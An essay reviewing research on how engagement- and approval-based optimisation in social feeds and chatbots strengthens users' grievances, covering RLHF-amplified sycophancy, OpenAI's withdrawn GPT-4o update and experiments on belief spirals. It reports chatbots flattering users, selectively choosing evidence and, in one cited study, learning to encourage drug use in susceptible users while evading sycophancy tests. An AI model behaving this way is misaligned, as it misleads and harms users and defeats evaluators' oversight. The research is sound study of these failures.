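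Suppose Ruth sees one post in which a councillor mocks people who complain about bins, and another in which a neighbour calls the council a bunch of crooks. She might reply furiously to the first and like the second, so a feed ranked by engagement could show her both. A feed ranked by what she says she wants to see would probably drop the councillor's post and keep the neighbour's. That would make her evening calmer without giving her any less reason to resent the council.

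When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and did not increase users' exposure to their own side. This does not reduce approval, because it reorders only tweets that a user rated equally. The result may also differ with more posts to choose from. Users might welcome civil posts from political opponents, but a pool of 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, probably contained few.

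The wording of survey questions also matters. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed reading them more, but the second kind made them feel their time was better spent and made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Optimising for answers to "did you enjoy this?" could therefore favour the same articles as optimising for clicks.

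### Demoting hostile posts

A platform can also decide to show less of a certain kind of post without asking users. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the browser-extension experiment described above. An early version of their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), explains the method. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' normal feeds and a third of the political posts.

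One group used an unchanged feed for three days, then spent seven days with a feed that pushed hostile posts far down, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, relative to a control group. Another group got extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and their feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. Short surveys inside the feed found matching changes in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the final survey.

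Curiously, adding about 11 hostile posts a day had as large an effect as pushing down about 85. Users may never have scrolled as far as many of the 85, and both estimates are imprecise. The extension also pushed down hostile posts from across the political spectrum, but the ones it added matched the reader's own politics. The added posts resemble those that remained in Milli and colleagues' approval-based feed.

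### Ranking by agreement across a divide

Bridging-based ranking still uses approval, but it promotes posts that people on different sides of a divide approve of. Suppose a post attacking the council gets approval from 90% of its critics and 10% of its supporters, while a post about how to report a missed collection gets 45% from each. If the groups are the same size, average approval is 50% for the attack and 45% for the advice, so an ordinary approval ranking puts the attack first. A simple bridging rule would score each post by its approval in the less favourable group, which would put the advice first, with 45% against 10% for the attack.

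X already uses the idea in Community Notes, a feature in which users write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The software models each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software decides whether to show a note mostly by its estimated helpfulness, which is high only if people with different viewpoints rate the note well. If people praise a note mainly because they share its politics, the software attributes their praise to that agreement instead of to the note's helpfulness.

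The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* describes an experiment by Jason Burton, Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen that compared bridging with other ways of ranking posts on a miniature social network. Nearly 500 people first reacted to short argumentative posts on political and social topics. About 1,000 others then reported their beliefs before and after reading feeds made from these posts. One ranking used engagement, another used bridging, and a third, which the researchers call "intelligence-based", promoted posts likely to change people's beliefs in a way that makes the group as a whole more accurate.

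Readers found high-engagement posts interesting, insightful and high-quality, but the posts tended to leave them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs. The evidence only partly supported the alternatives, and results varied a lot by topic. Bridging sometimes increased consensus, and intelligence-based ranking sometimes improved accuracy, mostly on topics with an objectively correct answer.

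Evidence from real feeds is no stronger. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the rule that added political posts likely to be valued by both sides did not significantly reduce polarisation by itself. Bridging can also rank true and important stories too low. If a journalist proved that housing officers take bribes, the council's supporters might dislike the story, and a bridging feed could rank it below advice about bins. Intelligence-based ranking avoids this problem only where somebody can establish the right answer, which nobody can do for the questions people argue about most.

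### Does engagement reward provocation and approval reward agreement?

These cases suggest that engagement objectives favour posts that provoke people, and so feed their grievances, while approval objectives favour posts that agree with them. Milli and colleagues' two feeds fit this pattern well. So does Facebook's experience with comments and angry faces, though the company's summaries don't show how users' grievances changed.

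The first half of the pattern does not hold in general, because engagement covers too many different actions. In Epstein and colleagues' data, likes and reposts tracked people's values fairly closely, and only replies did not. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A feed that ranks by engagement might therefore show more hostility only because it shows more political posts.

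It probably matters more whether people also take the measured action when they disagree. People reply to and comment on an opponent's posts as readily as a friend's, and they click an angry face in protest, but they mostly use likes, reposts and thumbs-up for things they endorse. If so, a feed that ranked purely by likes would behave more like an approval system, and training chatbots on thumbs-up would push them towards agreeing with their users.

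Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to posts from their own race or religion. People may therefore favour their own side deliberately in politics but more by reflex in other areas.

Agreement can strengthen a grievance, just as provocation can. The hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues added came from readers' own side, and they made readers colder towards the other side. Optimising for approval instead of engagement may replace posts that insult Ruth with posts that tell her she is right to be angry. The drop in anger would not be evidence that her resentment had stopped growing.

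Both routes seem to depend on an attitude the user already has, since a post can't offend or flatter her side unless she has one. This supports the claim that these systems mostly strengthen existing grievances, but only indirectly, because neither Milli and colleagues nor Epstein and colleagues followed anyone's attitudes over time.

### What the alternatives cost

Companies could change their objectives more easily if they lost no engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that showing people fewer hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on time spent, posting, likes or reposts. But these people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These are relative falls of 16% and 38%, though they could be due to chance. Kuaishou counted a rise of 0.021% in weekly retention as a success, so a company would want much more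 precise estimates than an experiment with 727 people can give.

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, argue that a patient platform could serve users better and lose very little engagement. In their model, the platform shows two items at a time and the user picks one or neither. Everybody likes the "popular" type a bit, while a small minority loves the "niche" type and the rest dislike it. Showing only popular items gets the most engagement. If the platform instead shows one of each until it has learned which group a user belongs to, users benefit far more, as the table shows.

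| How far ahead the platform looks | Change in engagement | Change in benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the next choice | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| Far ahead (each later choice counts 1% less) | −0.12% | +53.4% |

The large benefit comes from the model's extreme assumption that the smaller a minority is, the more each member gains. If one user in 1,000 loves niche items, each such item is worth 999 to her, while a popular one is worth 1. The average benefit is 1.86 when the platform shows only popular items. Finding these users adds about 1, which accounts for essentially all of the 53% gain. It adds almost nothing to engagement, because a click on a beloved item counts the same as a click on a tolerable one. The model is a good explanation of why click counts miss intense preferences, but the size of the gain shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

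Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop at which 18 content-ranking experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts can improve retention. Many of these platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking, but survey answers are scarce, so engagement still dominates. A company that sells users' attention to advertisers will also hesitate to adopt a ranking that shortens visits, even if users prefer it.

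Someone also has to decide whether a feed should follow the values of its designers, the average user or each individual, a question Epstein and colleagues raise. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) takes the last option and lets users set a weight for each of their values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

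Epstein told 404 Media that he worries about "value echo chambers", where people see only what fits their existing values. In Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, his co-author Michael Bernstein says that feeds should neither favour confrontation nor show people only what they agree with, and should help mend disagreements. Many people would probably support that, but it is a goal for society and some users will not share it. Piccardi and colleagues' list of eight hostile features involves the same kind of judgement, as does the choice of which divide a bridging system should bridge. Engagement ranking also involves such judgements, since somebody at Facebook decided that an angry face was worth five likes. If Ruth, after careful thought, asked for a feed consisting only of attacks on her council, a platform that had promised to follow her values would have to decide whether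 to give it to her.

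## Why do chatbots trained on approval agree with their users?

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot why the council skips her street on purpose, when in fact the lorry broke down twice. The chatbot could tell her about the breakdowns, or it could sympathise and explain why councils punish people who complain. If the people who judge its answers slightly prefer the sympathetic one, training will tend to make such answers more common.

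### What raters rewarded in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%.

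To look for a cause, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held fixed. No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

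Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. Persuasive answers that agreed with the misconception scored higher than bare corrections 95% of the time. This figure overstates how strongly the model rewards agreement, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, although on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answers still scored higher 45% of the time.

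Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's mistake and could not look anything up. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore come from difficulty in telling which answer is right.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Six percentage points sounds harmless, but training doesn't simply copy the raters' preferences. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, ideal training gives each answer a probability proportional to

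original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the chatbot is initially equally likely to agree with Ruth or to tell her about the lorry, and the reward model scores the agreeing answer 0.2 higher. Under the standard formula for reward models, that gap means raters would choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the chatbot then agrees 88% of the time.

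| Strength of the penalty (β) | Raters who prefer agreement | Chance that the trained chatbot agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 98% |

The result also depends on how often the chatbot agreed with Ruth before training. With β = 0.1, a chatbot that agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing only 7% of the time.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula to work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a chatbot more sycophantic. They prove that gentle optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Strong optimisation can increase it even if agreeing answers score lower on average, because the exponential gives very high scores disproportionate weight. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing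 answers score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, score 1.2. If the chatbot agrees half the time before training, agreement falls to 38% with gentle optimisation (β = 1) but rises to 92% with strong optimisation (β = 0.1).

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the chatbot's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers repeatedly sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

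This may be why optimisation had mixed effects in the 2023 study. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chatbot deferred less to wrong suggestions and repeated users' mistakes less often. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what they liked.

In theory, developers can fix this by subtracting just enough from the reward for agreeing with a mistaken user that training no longer makes such agreement more common. In Ruth's case, they would subtract 0.2. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained chatbot as little as possible, but they haven't tested it. The correction also requires software that can recognise agreement with a false belief, and the chatbot may learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

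They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. Thumbs-up clicks come from users judging answers to their own prompts, such as Ruth, who has a view of her bins that a crowd worker would not have.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI gave such clicks more influence over GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

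The update combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

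An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.1 higher than an agreeing answer, while the thumbs-up signal scores the agreeing answer 0.3 higher than the correction. If the chatbot agrees 50% of the time before training and β is 0.1, training on the main signal alone reduces agreement to 27%. If developers train on the sum of the two signals instead, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher and agreement rises to 88%.

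Before launch, OpenAI's update did well on offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had research under way on related problems, but none of the tests it used to decide launches measured sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and launched the update because users had responded well.

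By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The company's stated goal was sound throughout, since its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. The failure was in the training signals and the launch test. The test relied partly on thumbs-up rates and users' choices between answers, much the same evidence that the new reward signal used, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks was likely to do well on it.

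OpenAI then said it would treat issues such as hallucination, deception and problems with personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's impression. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

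This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it does not establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. To find out, OpenAI would need to retrain the model with the other changes but without that signal.

In an earlier, shorter report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But as with feeds, optimising for long-term satisfaction also increases the reward a system can get by changing what satisfies people.

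One experiment suggests that training chatbots on user ratings may cause worse behaviour than sycophancy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. It often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than it had before training. The researchers wrote the cues into the simulated users' backgrounds, so real users may be harder to tell apart.

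### How sycophantic are current models?

Tests that count every agreement as sycophancy overstate the problem, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts agreement only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. The study tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. Rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, as graded by another language model. Because the test was deliberately difficult, these rates don't show how often the chatbots wrongly agree in ordinary use. Still, the wide range suggests that developers can largely avoid this kind of sycophancy.

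The average rate was 34.2% for messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% for those in which the user seemed open to it. Chatbots may therefore be least likely to correct the people who most need it.

Giving the models information about the user also made them more sycophantic. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised the average rate of sycophancy by 7 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Its first report on GPT-4o nevertheless listed more personalisation among the remedies.

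Bhattacharjee and colleagues also re-examined the human judgements in the 2023 study's dataset and two others. The middle column below excludes the many pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable. The last column shows, for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

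| Dataset and raters | More agreeable answer won | Gap when the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers playing the user | 59% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public website | 59% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 52% | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter. Raters only slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user, and this preference was often strongest when the user was right.

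But even a small preference can be enough to raise agreement substantially. If a reward model learned only the 52% preference in the last row, the formula with β = 0.1 would raise agreement from 50% to a little over 70%. This isn't a forecast, because real reward models learn much else. But we can't tell from the size of a preference how much it will raise agreement unless we also know how strongly developers optimise for it.

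It matters more whether raters prefer agreement when the user is wrong, and the results vary between datasets. The largest gap is in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would predict this, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as the mix of topics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even data full of correct claims could teach a reward model to favour agreement in general.

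### Do users like agreement?

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared the accuracy of four versions of one chatbot with their user ratings. All four used GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their system prompts. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The baseline had no special instructions, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on ordinary questions and on questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

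| Version | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy under pressure | Accepted the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% |

The instructions hardly affected what the chatbot knew, but they greatly affected whether it stood by its answers. (The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

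Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. After statistical adjustment, the objective version's ratings on five-point scales were lower than the baseline's by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic versions' ratings did not differ significantly from the baseline's. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from the chatbot on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between chatbot versions.

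Training on these ratings would penalise making this chatbot more objective but would not clearly reward making it more sycophantic. Approval might therefore keep a chatbot about as agreeable as it already is without making it increasingly flattering. But the study did not separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself. The study also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so it can't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

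Users differ in how much they like being agreed with. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating, and some tested the chatbot with deliberately weak business ideas, which it endorsed. Others who were isolated or dealing with trauma sought out affirming answers for emotional support. People who post about flattery on Reddit are not a random sample, but an average approval rate would hide these differences.

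### Training on something other than approval

Companies say they already train on more than approval. OpenAI's 2025 account lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, consistency with the Model Spec and whether users like an answer. According to Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. But the GPT-4o update showed that the relative weights of such signals can matter more than which signals are included.

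Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want companies to offer at least one widely available mode that optimises for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and could ask the chatbot to be a concierge that does what they say, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Developers would measure success by outcomes such as less regret, progress towards the user's goals and more accurate beliefs.

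Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes arrive late and are hard to attribute to a particular answer. A company could look for early signs that predict them, as Pinterest did for return visits, but it would still be optimising a proxy, though perhaps a better one than a thumbs-up. An opt-in mode may also miss the people who most need it. Ruth, for example, has little reason to select a coach if she is sure that the council is persecuting her.

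### Other explanations for sycophancy

Training on approval may not be the only cause. A language model learns from human writing, in which people often agree with the person they are talking to, so it may lean towards agreement before anyone rates its answers. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. But a model has normally been fine-tuned on example answers by that stage, so the finding does not show that pretraining text alone was responsible.

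A chatbot may also agree because its developers trained it to do what users ask. If Ruth asks why the council skips her street on purpose, an obedient chatbot may treat her assumption as part of the task. This explanation fits Anderson and colleagues' description of the default assistant as a compliant concierge. It also fits Naveed and Fain's finding that a different system prompt raised accuracy under pressure from 59.6% to 81.9%, since the chatbot could evidently resist pressure when instructed to. But approval training could have produced the same default, so this result doesn't show which kind of training caused it.

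Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. For "social harmony", it instructed the judge to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. The researchers then trained a small model under each set of instructions and under a set that favoured the opposite value. Wrongful agreement averaged 39.9% under the original instructions and 36.9% under the opposing ones, and the gap was still growing when training ended. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it; randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

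Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to the word "sycophancy" because a sycophant flatters people for advantage, while a language model has no motives. They prefer "complacency", meaning a failure to question what the user says. But they attribute it to training data, reward signals and design, so they are mainly renaming the behaviour rather than proposing a different cause. "Complacency" also seems too weak for some cases, such as the model that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged harmful behaviour in the users who would reward it.

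Researchers could separate the causes by running the same tests on one model after each stage of its training. They could also train three copies of a model. The first would learn from human choices as collected, the second from the same choices rebalanced so that agreeing with a mistake no longer makes an answer more likely to be chosen, and the third only from instructions whose completion a program can check. If the first copy became much more sycophantic than the second, approval would be a major cause. If the third were just as sycophantic as the first, learning to follow instructions could be enough to explain the behaviour. To test whether a chatbot treats a user's belief as an instruction, researchers could attribute the same belief to a stranger, or ask the chatbot to correct any mistakes.

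Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined human preference data but did not train a model on it, so their study can't settle this. Shapira and colleagues come closer by comparing versions of a chatbot from before and after preference-based reinforcement learning. The later version agreed with users' mistakes more often, which suggests that this stage added to whatever sycophancy the model already had.

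## What does an agreeing chatbot do to the beliefs people bring to it?

A chatbot that agrees with someone can strengthen their belief because it usually gives reasons too. If Ruth suspects that the council skips collections on her street on purpose, the chatbot might cite another street that lost collections after its residents complained. Evidence like this is harder to discount than praise, especially if all of it is true. Without it, Ruth might enjoy being told she is right but become no more convinced, just as people often discount a salesman's compliments.

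### Evidence chosen to fit a belief

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) work out how this kind of evidence affects a perfectly rational user. The user follows Bayes' rule, so she changes her confidence in a hypothesis according to how much better it predicts the evidence than the alternatives do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that the council skips her street on purpose and a 40% chance that it does so by accident. The chatbot gives her one item of information at a time. If the council were acting on purpose, 60% of the items would point to a motive and 40% to an accident. If it were an accident, those proportions would be reversed. An item that points to a motive therefore multiplies her odds that the council is acting on purpose by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and an item that points to an accident divides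 them by 1.5.

In fact, the lorry broke down. An impartial chatbot draws its items from the real world, so 40% point to a motive, compared with 60% for an agreeing chatbot, which draws them as if Ruth's suspicion were true. The table shows how confident she becomes that the council acts on purpose if the items arrive in exactly these proportions and she keeps voicing the same suspicion.

| Items seen | Impartial chatbot | Agreeing chatbot |
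|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | 23% | 88% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 99% |

Ruth weighs every item in both columns correctly, without favouring evidence she likes. Her one mistake is to treat the items the agreeing chatbot gives her as a fair sample of the evidence.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that this kind of agreement doesn't bring users as a group any closer to the truth. Suppose 100 people start out like Ruth, 60% confident that the council acts on purpose. Sixty of them tell the chatbot that it does, and 40 say it is an accident. After one item from an agreeing chatbot, about 52 have seen something that points to a motive, and their confidence in a motive rises to 69%. The other 48 drop to 50%, so the average is still 60%. If they all carry on, voicing each view in proportion to how likely they think it is, nearly everyone becomes certain, about 60 of a motive and 40 of an accident,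 whatever happened to the lorry.

To test the idea on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a number game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960 and had 557 participants play it with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each player saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. The chatbot then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 also fits that guess, so it wouldn't show a player that the guess is too narrow, whereas 2-8-14 would.

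| Sequences the chatbot gave | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to the chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When the chatbot had no instructions on which sequences to choose, it served players about as badly as when it had to confirm every guess. Most players who were given random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they at least lost confidence in their wrong guesses.

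In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to make players feel intelligent and correct, but had no instructions about sequences. In this group, 11.8% of players found the rule, more than in the group whose chatbot had no special instructions. The difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that the choice of examples did more damage than the lack of criticism.

The game took about five minutes, and nobody is very attached to a rule about even numbers. The chatbot may also have interpreted each guess as a request for examples that fit it. In that case, its choices came from following instructions rather than from training on approval, though the effect on the player would be the same.

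### A chatbot that may only tell the truth

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to test two remedies: stopping the chatbot from making things up, and warning users that it may flatter them.

In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a user wants to know which of two answers is true and starts with 50% confidence in each. In every round, she voices one of the answers, choosing it with probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives the response that will most raise her confidence in the answer she has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The researchers call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if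 she becomes at least 99% confident of the false answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π.

A "naive" user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. She hardly ever spirals when π is 0, but does so significantly more often at 0.1 and 50% of the time at 1. When π is 1, the responses carry no information about the world, so she becomes certain of whichever answer she happened to voice first. Because these users begin with no opinion, agreement in the simulation creates beliefs as well as strengthening them, much as chance clicks did for the indifferent user in Jiang and colleagues' model of feeds.

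Stopping a chatbot from inventing facts gives limited protection, because it can still choose which true facts to report. Suppose it has two facts, each with an independent 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and it reports whichever suits the user. Both facts point to the truth 36% of the time, so a user who states the false answer sees support for it the other 64% of the time, although only 40% of the facts point that way. With five facts to choose from, the chatbot could support her 92% of the time, and a chatbot that searches the web has far more than five.

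An "informed" user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π from its responses while she tries to answer the question. The table shows when each kind of user spirals significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent facts | π of 0.1 or more | π from 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Chatbot states only true facts | π of 0.1 or more | π of 0.2 or more |

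Informed users spiral much less often overall. If the chatbot nearly always echoes them, they notice and stop learning from it. They are most at risk when it echoes them at an intermediate rate, because it is then useful often enough to deserve some trust. Chandra and colleagues also found that a flattering chatbot that told only the truth misled informed users more often than one that made things up, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

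They suggest that π, the rate at which a chatbot selects facts to please the user, is between 50% and 70% for leading chatbots. But the study behind that estimate measured how often chatbots changed their answers when users objected. According to Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), the overall figure of 58% includes cases in which the user was right. Batista and Griffiths report that the chatbots switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. Neither percentage measures π, so its real value is unknown.

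Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it is unsurprising that people are too. But their ideal reasoner gives every fact its full weight and has no source on the subject except the chatbot. A stubborn or incurious user would be less vulnerable, and so would Ruth if she had another source, such as a neighbour who saw the lorry break down.

### Experiments on personal conflicts

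Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied something closer to Ruth's complaint. They first gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The chatbots took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

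In three experiments, 2,405 people then got replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In two, they imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the difference endorsement made on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
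|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Some participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those the chatbot had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had endorsed. Neither a neutral tone nor the "AI" label weakened the effect on people's judgements. The effect was stronger in people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair. Real users may therefore resemble Chandra and colleagues' naive user more than the informed one.

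These effects are large for one conversation, but they measure the difference between an approving chatbot and a disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people tended to read it as agreement. Some or even most of the difference could therefore come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people that they were wrong.

A later study with a neutral chatbot gives some reason to think so. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. After a single conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results can be true. Still, the later result is a reason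 not to assume that the gap Cheng and colleagues found shows a grievance growing.

### Experiments on political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. They surveyed people before and after they talked to a chatbot, which is a more direct test of whether agreement strengthens a view someone already holds.

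In the first experiment described in Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group got GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

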